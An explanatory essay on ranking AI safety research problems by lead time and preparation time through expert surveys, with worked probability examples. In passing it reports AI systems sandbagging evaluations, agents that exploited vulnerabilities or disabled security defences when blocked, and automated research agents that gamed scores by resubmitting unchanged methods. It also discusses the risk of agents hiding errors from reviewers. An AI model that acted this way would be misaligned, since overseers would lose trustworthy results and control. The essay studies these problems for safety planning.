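# Using expert judgement to rank AI safety research problems by lead time and preparation need

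## What experts are asked to rank, and why time matters

Expert elicitation is a structured way to collect judgements, usually as numbers, from people who know a subject. Planners use it when they need an estimate but have too little data to calculate one. In AI safety, the field that works to prevent severe harm from artificial intelligence, researchers use it to help decide what to work on first. They list problems, ask experts to score each one, and combine the scores into a ranking.

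A safety problem is one item on such a list. Some items are research questions, while others are pieces of engineering or public policy. The lists are long. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical research alone into 105 sub-areas. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) started with 60 candidate projects in AI security and then invited workshop participants to add more.

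### Four safety problems

Evaluating dangerous capabilities means testing what harm a model could do or help a person do. For instance, testers check whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon, whether it can break into a computer network, or how well it deceives people. The results also have to be believable, but a model may "sandbag", meaning it does worse on a test than it could. O'Brien and colleagues point out that developers can also have a motive to understate a model's abilities if a high score would bring regulation.

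A second problem is overseeing AI agents. An agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It may write and run code, browse the web and use a company's internal tools. Oversight means tracking these actions and stopping harmful ones before they do damage. Gekker and colleagues explain that ordinary computer security suits agents poorly because an agent combines an employee's broad access to the organisation's systems with an outside attacker's ability to act on a scale that overwhelms security staff. They also cite research in which agents on harmless tasks responded to obstacles by exploiting vulnerabilities or disabling security defences, although nobody had told them to attack anything.

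Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model. A developer can inspect every number in a trained model and still not know why it gave one answer rather than another. Researchers look for the internal features and circuits that represent concepts, and for ways to extract what a model has learned about the world but does not include in its output. Parts of this work are close to practical use, but much of it is basic science, where it is hard to predict when a question will be answered.

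The last problem is securing model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has, for most purposes, the model. Gekker and colleagues describe them as the product of billions of dollars of research and a priority target for foreign intelligence services. The defences they propose include running models inside protected hardware and building a tamper-resistant module to hold the weights. Designing, manufacturing and installing this hardware takes time, which a larger budget can only partly reduce.

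### Why importance does not settle the order

Money and skilled researchers are both scarce, and O'Brien and colleagues worry that funders without a ranking will back the most visible laboratories or the prevailing research fashion. The standard response to such shortages in risk management is to prioritise. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, cite the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tells organisations to triage, and the international standard ISO 31000, which advises them to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood (*p × h* for a risk with probability *p* of causing harm *h*) and spend effort in proportion.

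That product ranks risks by size, but when to start work on them depends mostly on two other quantities. Lead time is the time from today until a working solution must be in use. Preparation time is the time from the start of serious work until a solution is in use.

An invented example shows why deadlines and lead times matter. Suppose one team must solve two problems, and problem A could cause ten times as much harm as problem B. The team has 15 years to solve A, and the work takes three. It has six years to solve B, and the work takes five. If the team works in order of importance, it solves A in year 3 and B in year 8, two years too late. If it works in order of deadline, it solves B in year 5 and A in year 8, with a year to spare on B and seven on A.

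This only works if the estimates are about right. If the true deadline for A were seven years away instead of 15, the team that started with B would finish A a year late, and A threatens ten times the harm. So importance still matters, because it determines how much harm a mistaken date could do, and which problems to choose when several have to start now and there are too few people for all of them.

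Even a distant problem may need work now. A Slate Star Codex post on what AI researchers believe about superintelligence points out that someone can think AI is coming soon and will be perfectly safe, or that it is a long way off and preparation has to begin now. The second position makes sense if the preparation is slow. A problem that has 15 years of lead time and needs 14 years of work has to be started within a year, whereas one that has five years of lead time and needs two years of work can wait up to three.

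Timing already shapes research plans. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. The DeepMind researchers assume that nobody knows when AGI will arrive and that it could plausibly be soon. They therefore focus on "anytime" measures, which a developer can apply to current models whenever needed. They leave out foundational research that could take many years, even though they think it may bring greater safety benefits.

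This rule is sensible for a developer who must have something ready at short notice, but it is less obviously right for the field as a whole. The same uncertainty also leaves long timelines plausible, and on a long timeline foundational work would be ready in time if it started now but might not be if it started in five years. Much depends on when advanced systems arrive. In public statements that O'Brien and colleagues collected in 2025, the heads of leading AI companies suggested that human-level systems would arrive within two to five years. If a solution had to be in place by then, a problem that takes four years to solve would be solved a year early if the systems arrived in five years, and two years late if they arrived in two.

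### Asking experts for what nobody has measured

Analysts can count AI harms that already happen daily, such as privacy violations and deepfake fraud. They have no comparable record for catastrophes caused by a large theft of model weights, because none has happened yet. Preparation times are just as hard to look up. Nobody has finished solving the problem of overseeing capable agents, for example, so there is no past case to use in estimating how long it takes.

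Extrapolation does not help much here. Van Veen and Ortt (2026), in *Anticipatory Methods for the Emergence of Radically New Technologies*, argue that conventional forecasting relies on stable relationships and historical data, which radically new technologies often lack. Saeri and colleagues similarly recommend consulting experts about AI risk because data on many risks are limited and the landscape changes quickly. Asking experts is a way to collect the partial evidence each of them holds, together with their reasons.

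The organisers of such an exercise can choose among several formats. Four of them matter most for ranking safety problems:

- In a one-round survey, each expert answers a questionnaire once, alone, and the organisers average the answers, as O'Brien and colleagues did with 53 respondents.
- In the Delphi method, experts answer in repeated anonymous rounds, see the group's answers and reasons between rounds, and may revise their own, as the 272 experts of Saeri and colleagues did.
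- In a workshop, experts meet, discuss the list and score it together or side by side.
- An anticipation rating is a score for how much a field deserves attention now, which the organisers build from experts' ratings of its significance, timing and openness; one such metric comes from Geneva.

All four produce statements of belief. Saeri and colleagues say that their own probabilities summarise what the panel thinks and are not calibrated real-world frequencies. Such beliefs can also be biased. Dannemand Andersen, Bevolo and Ilevbare (2023), in *Technology Foresight for Public Funding of Innovation*, a European Commission report, note that over-optimism among experts is well documented, and they recommend panels with varied backgrounds as a partial remedy.

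A deeper objection to asking for dates comes from van Veen and Ortt, who argue that forecasting is appropriate only where the uncertainty is mainly epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing knowledge that somebody could in principle supply. Where the uncertainty goes beyond missing knowledge, they prefer methods that explore several plausible futures, and they doubt that a time horizon means much. Safety problems probably involve both kinds of uncertainty. An experienced engineer can estimate how long it takes to build and install a hardware module, but when a model will first be able to escape its developer's control depends partly on choices that companies and governments have not yet made. Experts asked for a year will give one in both cases, but a planner should trust the hardware estimate more.

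### What existing exercises measure

Published rankings in AI safety and security mostly leave out dates. The table compares three of them with a South Korean national technology survey, described by Dannemand Andersen and colleagues, that included a question about dates.

| Exercise | What experts judged | Where time comes in |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Importance and tractability of technical research areas | Progress that $10 million could buy over two years |
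| Saeri and colleagues | Probability and severity of harm from 24 risks; who is vulnerable; who is responsible | One five-year window for every risk |
| Gekker and colleagues | Importance of AI security projects, and the effort each would take | Neither headline ranking is a date or a duration |
| South Korea's national foresight survey | Importance of 241 future technologies, the year each arrives, and the policies it needs | A year for every technology |

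None of the three AI exercises gives a planner a start date. For example, O'Brien and colleagues tied tractability, the degree to which extra effort would bring progress, to a budget of $10 million and a period of two years. They chose these limits because funders make decisions on about that scale, and they acknowledge that slow research scores lower as a result. The average score doesn't show whether a problem scored low because the work is slow, which is a reason to start early, or because it needs far more than $10 million, which is a reason to look for a larger funder.

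Ranking problems by severity over a fixed window has a similar limit. An expert who sees a 20% chance of catastrophe within five years gives the same answer whether she thinks it would come next spring or in the last month of the window. Someone choosing between a quick patch and a four-year programme needs to know the timing.

A ranking by cost-effectiveness is closer to a work plan than a ranking by importance. Gekker and colleagues weighed each area's importance against the effort it would take and the amount of work already under way, counting money, organisational complexity and coordination as effort. The resulting list was almost completely different. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI assets ranked first for importance, while a shared library of security tools and guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness. Only two areas made the top ten on both: sharing information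 about incidents, and a risk management framework for AI agents. The tamper-resistant module for weights ranked eighth for importance but did not make the cost-effectiveness list. The experts may well have considered duration when they scored effort, but readers can't recover it from a combined score, because two hard projects can get the same score even if one takes six months and the other six years.

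Large panels can answer questions about dates item by item, as 2,147 experts did in the first round of the Korean survey and 1,617 did in the second. But the year in which a technology will probably arrive differs from both lead time and preparation time. A safety planner wants to know when a solution has to exist and how long people would need to produce it if they began in earnest, and either answer can change without the other.

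Three brief searches found no published exercise in which experts answered both questions for each problem, though one may exist. For now, a planner who wants to order work by time has to infer the times from ratings designed for other purposes or run a new elicitation.

Expert estimates of lead time are likely to go out of date quickly, partly because lead times, unlike importance ratings, shrink simply because time passes. A lead time of three years, stated in October 2025, is two years in October 2026 if nothing else has changed. If progress in AI has also brought the deadline forward by a year, only one year remains. A problem that needs two more years of work would have fit within the original three years, but it can no longer be finished in time.

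The field moves quickly, so the second kind of change is hard to dismiss. O'Brien and colleagues received their last response on 4 March 2025 and published in May. By then, they report, new safety and security challenges had emerged, including some connected with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They suggest updating such a survey continuously. Updating is even more important when experts estimate dates, and each estimate should at least be labelled with the day the expert gave it.

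## Defining lead time, warning time and preparation time

Planners and experts need to define their dates the same way before they can discuss when to start on a problem. The most important is the need date, by which a working solution must be in use to prevent serious harm. A method that exists only in a paper isn't in use, and neither is a security module that engineers have designed but not installed.

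Three durations connect the need date to the work:

| Quantity | Starts | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time, *L* | Today | At the need date |
| Warning time, *W* | At the first sign clear enough to prompt action | At the need date |
| Preparation time, *P* | When serious work begins | When a solution is in use |

Slack is *L* − *P*, the time left over if work starts today. If it is negative, the solution comes too late even if work starts immediately.

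"Lead time" has another common meaning that can distort survey answers. In manufacturing and purchasing, it is the time between placing an order and receiving the goods, which is a preparation time. An engineer asked for the lead time of a tamper-resistant module might answer "four years", meaning that the factory needs four years to deliver it. A planner might then record that nobody needs the module for four years and see less reason to hurry, when the long delivery time is a reason to start early. A questionnaire should spell out the meaning, for example by asking how many years remain until a working solution must be in use.

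### Two tests for when to start

If serious work starts today, a solution will be in use *P* years from now. The need date is *L* years from now, so starting today is soon enough if *P* ≤ *L*.

Many institutions start work only when something forces them to. If they start at the first clear sign of a problem, the solution is ready *P* years after the sign and needed *W* years after it, so waiting is safe only if *P* ≤ *W*. While the sign is still in the future, *W* is shorter than *L*, so this test is harder to pass than *P* ≤ *L*. Problems that pass the *P* ≤ *L* test but fail the *P* ≤ *W* test are awkward because people can solve them in time only if they start before the evidence is clear.

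The length of *W* depends partly on who has to be convinced. A strange test result might convince a company's safety team but not a legislature. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, worry that if each advance in AI is modest, people may never agree that something serious is happening. They suggest choosing a trigger point beforehand, such as when AI systems have automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. An agreed trigger could lengthen the warning time without moving the need date, because people would spend less time arguing about whether the sign was real.

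### A worked example

In an invented example, a problem has a median lead time of four years, a median preparation time of three years and a median warning time of one year. Counting from October 2026, the need date is October 2030 and the clear sign comes in October 2029. A team that starts now finishes a year early, but one that waits for the sign finishes in October 2032, two years late.

No expert is that sure of the dates, so we can instead assume that each duration follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed. This suits durations because they can't be negative and because projects tend to overrun by more than they underrun. If the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.6 for the lead time, the lead time has an 80% chance of falling between 1.9 and 8.6 years. If it is 0.5 for the preparation time, the preparation time has an 80% chance of falling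 between 1.6 and 5.7 years.

Suppose also that *L* and *P* are independent. The solution is late if *P* > *L*, that is, if ln *P* − ln *L* > 0. This difference is also normal, with mean ln 3 − ln 4 = −0.288 and standard deviation √(0.5² + 0.6²) = 0.781. Zero is therefore 0.288 ÷ 0.781 = 0.37 standard deviations above the mean, so the probability that the solution is late is about 36%.

So the median slack is a little under one year, yet the team has more than one chance in three of being late. Starting a year later raises that chance to about 51%. With the same spreads, the chance would fall to 10% only if the median lead time were about 2.7 times the median preparation time, or a little over eight years for a three-year job.

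Waiting for the sign is much worse. If the warning time has a median of one year and a log standard deviation of 0.6, the mean of ln *P* − ln *W* is ln 3 = 1.099, which is 1.41 standard deviations above zero, so the solution comes late about 92% of the time. In about 5% of cases, this model gives a warning time longer than the lead time, which would mean that the sign has already appeared. A planner who is certain that it hasn't can discard those cases, which raises the failure rate to about 94%.

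Actual estimates can be far more spread out than this. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gives his own distribution for the arrival of transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years to 100. This arrival date can stand in for a need date, though it isn't the need date for every safety problem. If the median lead time is 12 years and there is a one-in-ten chance that it is under three, the three-year job has about a 12% chance of being late under a lognormal model, even though the median lead time is four times the median preparation time.

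Ord also rejects waiting until the dates become clearer. He expects them to stay uncertain until shortly before the events, when only crude responses will still be possible. In effect, he forecasts that *W* will be short.

### When the two times move together

*L* and *P* are probably not independent. Rapid progress in AI would shorten *L* for many problems by bringing their need dates closer, and it might also shorten *P* by giving researchers better tools. But if the progress came from an unfamiliar kind of system, researchers would have to discard some of what they knew, and *P* would grow as *L* shrank.

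Correlation changes the spread of the difference between the logarithms. If *a* and *b* are the two log standard deviations and *r* is the correlation between the logarithms, the standard deviation of the difference is √(*a*² + *b*² − 2*rab*). For the invented problem, with the same *r* applied to *P* and *W*, the results are:

| Correlation | Late if work starts today | Late if work starts at the sign |
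|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 38% | 88% |
| 0 | 36% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 98% |
| 0.9 | 14% | Over 99% |

A positive correlation makes the outcome more predictable, which helps only if the median case is already on time. The team that waits is late in the median case, and a positive correlation removes most of the cases in which it would have been on time by luck.

Separate medians for *L* and *P* don't show how the two are correlated. To find out, the organisers could ask each expert how long preparation would take if the need date came early, and how long if it came late.

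### What makes preparation long

More people can speed up some work, but not serial work, in which each step has to wait for the one before. If a problem requires *k* years of serial work and another *m* person-years that a team can divide among its members, *n* people need roughly *k* + *m*/*n* years. With two serial years and 20 divisible person-years, five people take six years, 20 people take three, and 100 people take 2.2. The problem will take at least two years however many people work on it.

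Some alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, think that serial work is the bottleneck. In their toy model, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of those in separate five-year pieces, all in parallel if there are enough researchers. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people join in. These four can also run in parallel, so the shortest possible preparation time is 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, there is one year of slack. A project that finished all 900 divisible person-years but brought AGI two years closer would leave preparation one year short.

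The argument is based on the history of mathematics and physics, where a new framework has sometimes required one person to spend years rebuilding the basic concepts, or a new generation who hadn't grown up with the old ones. If alignment needs several rounds of this, a rush of talent and money in the final five years won't be enough. Work that mainly involves observing how existing models behave is easier to divide among many researchers.

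Critics reply that the examples come from theory, which is unusually serial, whereas engineering can speed up enormously when a country assigns many people to it, as in wartime. Defenders answer that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem, and that the serial work would make it one. Critics also argue that nobody knows in advance which questions are serial, and that finding out may depend on results from the divisible work. Finally, they doubt that anyone needs a complete theory, because a set of practical techniques might be good enough for the next generation of systems, which could then help with the generation after that.

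The size of the serial part matters most, and estimates of it vary widely. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord accepts that some research has to follow a long sequence, much as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. But he is less certain about this than about any other factor he considers. The business examples he knows of involve a couple of years at most, far less than the 25 years in the toy model.

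If a problem needs specialists who don't exist yet, *P* also includes the years it takes to train them. Ord's 2026 essay lists earning a doctorate, founding a research field and teaching promising students among the projects that bring benefits only after several years. About ten years earlier, when Ord first met Allan Dafoe, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners.

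Then somebody has to adopt the solution. A developer has to check that a new training method doesn't damage its product, and a government may have to change its rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and that superintelligent AI wouldn't necessarily speed this up much. Officials may also be slow to use good AI advice because procurement rules forbid it or they don't trust it. A researcher who estimates *P* from the date of a likely breakthrough will leave out the time adoption takes.

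### The case for leaving a problem until later

So far *P* has been the same whenever work starts, but later researchers may have better tools that shorten it. Suppose a job takes three years if it starts today and one year if it starts in two years' time. The job finishes three years from now either way, but starting later takes a third of the work. Deferring a problem by *d* years brings the finish forward only if it cuts the preparation time by more than *d* years. If the cut is smaller than *d* years, deferral still saves labour, but the work finishes later and there is less slack.

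Ord (2014) argues for deferring research because of what he calls nearsightedness: the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who spends a decade on the safety of self-improving AI may find that another risk mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

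He made exceptions for work that corrects a field's direction, improves people's skills or brings in more labour. He suggested that an hour spent building a movement early on could yield a hundred hours of labour later. He advised favouring such work for about a decade, then moving towards research on specific risks.

In 2014 Ord relied on a survey whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, 26 years ahead. His own 2026 median for transformative AI is 12 years ahead. The definitions differ, but nearsightedness is clearly a weaker reason to wait than it was in 2014. Even so, he now thinks people in the field underrate projects that take five years or more, because long timelines are still plausible.

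In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) starts from the opposite presumption. All else being equal, he prefers earlier work and work on risks that might come early, because nobody knows when each risk will arrive, extra work brings diminishing returns, and more people will probably work on these risks in future.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the need date comes soon, when the field has done 1,000 hours of work, and a 90% chance that it comes late, after 100,000 hours. If the value of an extra hour is inversely proportional to the total hours already worked, an hour is worth 100 times as much in the early case. Despite its low probability, the early case accounts for over 90% of the expected value of an hour worked today. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* similarly concludes that the field may be underinvesting in scenarios where AI comes soon, even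 though they are relatively unlikely, because there will be no later chance to address them.

Ord and Cotton-Barratt disagree less than it seems, because Ord's presumption is about how much a worker knows and Cotton-Barratt's is about how crowded the field is. A planner has to judge which of these is changing faster for the problem at hand.

The newer argument for deferral is that AI will do the work. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept it in some cases. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, for instance, searching for drug candidates by hand has limited value now. But deferral to AI works only if the help arrives, and the remaining preparation finishes, before the need date. They describe several ways for this to fail:

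- The challenge may come first. People could use AI of middling ability to seize power before anyone has a superintelligent system to help stop them.
- The opportunity may close. The United States and China might agree today to share the benefits of superintelligence, while neither knows who will build it, but the winner would have little reason to agree afterwards.
- The remaining work may still be slow, as with treaties and the education of decision-makers.

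*Which questions can't we punt?*, a 2026 essay on AI strategy, favours deferral more strongly. It recommends that strategy researchers concentrate on decisions that people must make before research capacity reaches 100 times today's level, which it roughly guesses will take five years, with a range of about 1.5 to 15. It recommends deferring questions about space governance or the alignment of superintelligence unless there is a positive reason to take them up now. It still recommends a brief first look at most deferred questions, in case they have been misjudged, and accepts that some need so much serial time that work should begin now.

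For the invented problem with four years of lead time, help that arrives in five years is a year too late, even if it then solves the problem immediately. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* adds that some work aimed at long timelines loses value if people put it off. So a problem's date alone doesn't settle whether it can wait, and neither does its urgency unless people can do something useful now.

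### What automated researchers have done so far

There is now some direct evidence on whether AI can shorten preparation. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported that AI agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried a similar approach on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

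The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model, and the agents shared their results. A monitor rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

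The researchers scored each method by the share of the safety gap it closed on each benchmark, (score − baseline) ÷ (perfect score − baseline), and combined the results from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean. If a method fails to improve on even one benchmark, its overall score is therefore zero. They also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

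Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. The best agent method won on all seven, overtaking the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans submitted an idea once and couldn't revise it, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The most striking result, that agents closed 85% of the deception gap and humans closed 20%, also compares the agents' best methods with the average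 human proposal. Anthropic reports that the agents' lead over the best human proposal on deception was 20%.

In another trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. That is fast, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score came from the same automated audit that the agent was trying to improve.

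This suggests that one part of *P*, the search for a training method once good benchmarks exist, has become very short. People had already spent time building those benchmarks, and the gains didn't generalise when the agents worked against only one. The study's original title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, was broader than the later one, which is limited to well-characterised failures. A planner who expects agents to do the later work has a reason to start on the measurements now.

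Chen and colleagues name two kinds of problem where the speed may not carry over. New or rare failures have no benchmark for the agents to improve against. Other failures may appear only after a system has worked for days, which makes every experiment slow. If each test took five days instead of half an hour, five agents would need about five months to try 150 methods. The study also didn't check whether the gains survive extensive further training, as they would have to in a commercial model.

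The agents sometimes cheated, too. The researchers caught 39 attempts in 1,601, or 2.4%. In most of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute see a larger danger in research that has no clear measure of success. They argue that people make systematic errors when judging some alignment questions, such as how far a test result applies to a much more capable system. Agents trained to win human approval would then make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. Agents that share weights and training data may also make the same mistakes as each other, so a hundred studies may provide much less independent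 evidence than they appear to.

In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Here, people might discover them only after a company has deployed a dangerous system. A planner who relies on deferral therefore risks ending preparation too early. The agents could deliver a convincing but flawed solution before the need date, the team would stop work, and the true *P* would turn out to be longer than *L*.

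## Writing the list of problems and the questions

Before the organisers write any questions, they have to turn their subject into items that somebody could finish, because experts can only estimate a lead time or a preparation time for something definite. "A test that shows whether a model is hiding an ability" could have a finishing date, but "interpretability" has none because it is a field of study.

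### Where the items come from

Published research agendas are the easiest place to start. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) sorts technical work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. Other lists are also available. O'Brien and colleagues used a list of research areas, Saeri and colleagues used a list of risks, and Gekker and colleagues used a list of projects. A risk such as AI-enabled cyberattack has no preparation time until somebody names a countermeasure. Organisers who combine such lists should rewrite every item as a thing to deliver.

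A borrowed list also has gaps, and the panel probably won't fill them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. In one part, 1,345 respondents rated 11 worrying scenarios and could add another. Only 115 did so, although they rated three-quarters of the additions a "substantial" or "extreme" concern. It is better to collect suggestions before the rating starts, because the other experts can't rate an item that one of them adds at the end.

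### How finely to divide them

Suppose that overseeing AI agents has two parts. In one year, companies will need complete logs of what agents do, and the logging takes one year to build. In five years, they will need a way to detect agents that conceal their aims, which takes four years to build. Both parts can be ready on time, with no slack for the logging and one year of slack for the detection method.

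If the organisers merge them, a careful expert will give the earlier need date and the longer preparation time, because the item isn't finished until both parts are. The merged item has a lead time of one year, a preparation time of four years, and a slack of −3 years. In general, if people work on the parts in parallel, the merged slack is min(*Lᵢ*) − max(*Pᵢ*), which is never greater than the smallest slack among the parts. Broad items therefore tend to look more urgent than narrow ones.

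Rankings by probability have a similar problem. A risk with a 24% chance of causing a catastrophe ranks above one with a 10% chance, but if the organisers split it into three non-overlapping parts of 8% each, all three rank below the 10% risk. The organisers can't always fix this by adding the probabilities back together. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions against combining the probabilities in the 24-risk study, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact.

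That arithmetic works only if experts judge the parts and the whole consistently, and people often don't. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked students for the probability that a death had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58%. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the corresponding figures were 32% and 53%. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect. People usually judge a category as more probable when they see its parts, perhaps because the parts remind them of cases they would otherwise overlook.

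The effect also makes people underestimate whatever a list omits. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. With the full diagram, people assigned about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Other participants saw a diagram with three of the main branches missing. They should have assigned about 47% to this category to cover the missing branches, but they assigned only 14%. Experienced mechanics also tended to overlook the omissions. When the diagram split one branch into two, people gave it more weight.

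A few badly chosen examples can have the opposite effect. *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) found that people thought death from disease less likely when the description listed unusual causes, such as pneumonia and cirrhosis, followed by "any other disease". But when Grace and colleagues added an example about bias to their description of AI safety research, respondents' views on its priority didn't change.

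The effect of splitting an item into parts was measured on deaths and car faults, and its size may differ for safety problems. Organisers can measure it by giving half the panel a merged item and the other half its parts. If they don't, a reasonable rule is to split an item when its parts have different need dates or require different specialists, and to merge items when the same work would finish both.

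A long list also means that fewer experts assess each item. Grace and colleagues asked about 39 tasks but gave each respondent only four, chosen at random, and still received around 250 estimates per task. If 50 experts each assessed six items from a list of 60, each item would receive only about five estimates.

### Naming an event that people could observe

The AI Impacts surveys show how much a small change in the event can matter. One question concerns "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another concerns "full automation of labour", when machines could do the same for every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Since the 2016 survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), they have been decades apart:

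| Survey year | 50% chance: all tasks | 50% chance: all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row comes from *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the edition that AI Impacts published in September 2026. The Hungarian financial news site Portfolio reported the dates in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The researchers answered in December 2024, so their answers were well over a year old on publication.

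Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap between the answers about tasks and those about occupations. Only the question about tasks included the instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered four particular jobs and then named one they expected to be among the last to become automatable. Thinking about a job that is so hard to automate may have led them to give later dates.

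The gap also appears in the raw responses from 2023, so it doesn't come from the way the analysts combined the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that among people who answered in years, the median wait for a 50% chance was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations. He recommends treating the two as one question, which gives a pooled date of 2073. That seems a fair summary of the panel's opinion, but a planner who needs a deadline still doesn't know which event the experts had in mind.

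The threshold in a question also affects the forecast. In a 2018 survey reported in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), the median respondent expected an even chance of automating 90% of human tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50 years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used a looser definition than AI Impacts, requiring machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. A safety question that says only "most attacks" or "reliable detection" leaves each expert to choose a threshold.

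A better example is a question from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey that opened in April 2026. The survey asked in what year an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert answered 2030, and the median superforecaster, a generalist with an accurate record in forecasting tournaments, answered 2028. Anyone can later check which answer was closer, because METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the measurements.

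"Solved" also needs a precise definition. Grace and colleagues called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could make AI do it within a year. In their question about all tasks, they told respondents to ignore adoption. But a safety problem is solved only once a measure is in use, so the question should specify how well the measure has to work and which organisations have to be using it.

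Need dates are harder to check, because if the solution arrives in time, the harm never happens and nobody can tell when it would have. Organisers can instead name an event that would show AI has the capability that makes the harm possible, such as an AI agent completing a specified attack in a controlled test. This event may come somewhat before or after the true need date, so organisers should say which they expect.

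It also matters whether experts are predicting the event or other people's opinions. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's long-running panel estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a "rapid" progress scenario, and the average answer was 23%. The institute's report originally presented this as the probability of rapid progress, and a discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP* records the correction. If every expert were certain that 23% of colleagues would choose that scenario, the average would also be 23%, however likely they thought the scenario itself was.

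### Stating what experts should assume

In the earlier example of serial work, five people needed six years and 20 people needed three. Two experts who agree completely about that problem could answer "six years" and "three years" because they assumed different team sizes. The organisers would then mistake this difference in staffing assumptions for a disagreement about the science.

Expected help from AI is just as important. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers. Those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. If a questionnaire doesn't mention AI help, a panel of company researchers may give shorter preparation times only because they expect better tools.

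Organisers can ask experts the same question under two stated conditions, as Saeri and colleagues did for risks. With no extra intervention, their experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. When the experts assumed reasonable, cost-effective mitigations, the number of such risks fell to five. For preparation time, one condition might be the current number of researchers with current tools, and the other a much larger team or AI agents that can run most experiments.

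The question about the need date should also include an assumption that nobody solves the problem. Otherwise, an expert may put the date far in the future because she expects somebody to solve it, which makes the work look less urgent even though her answer depends on people doing it. She should assume the same pace of AI progress throughout, since assuming rapid progress for *P* and slow progress for *L* would make both estimates too optimistic.

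### Choosing the form of answer

A scale from 1 to 5 is quick and can help shorten a long list, but "4 for urgency" can't show whether a three-year job will finish on time. It can also combine two judgements in one number. Grace and colleagues say they can't tell whether respondents who found a scenario concerning thought it especially likely or especially disastrous.

If experts give single dates, a planner can subtract one from another but can't see how uncertain the experts are. A planner who needs to know the chance of being late can ask for the probability that an event happens within 10, 20 and 40 years, or for quantiles, the number of years until that probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%.

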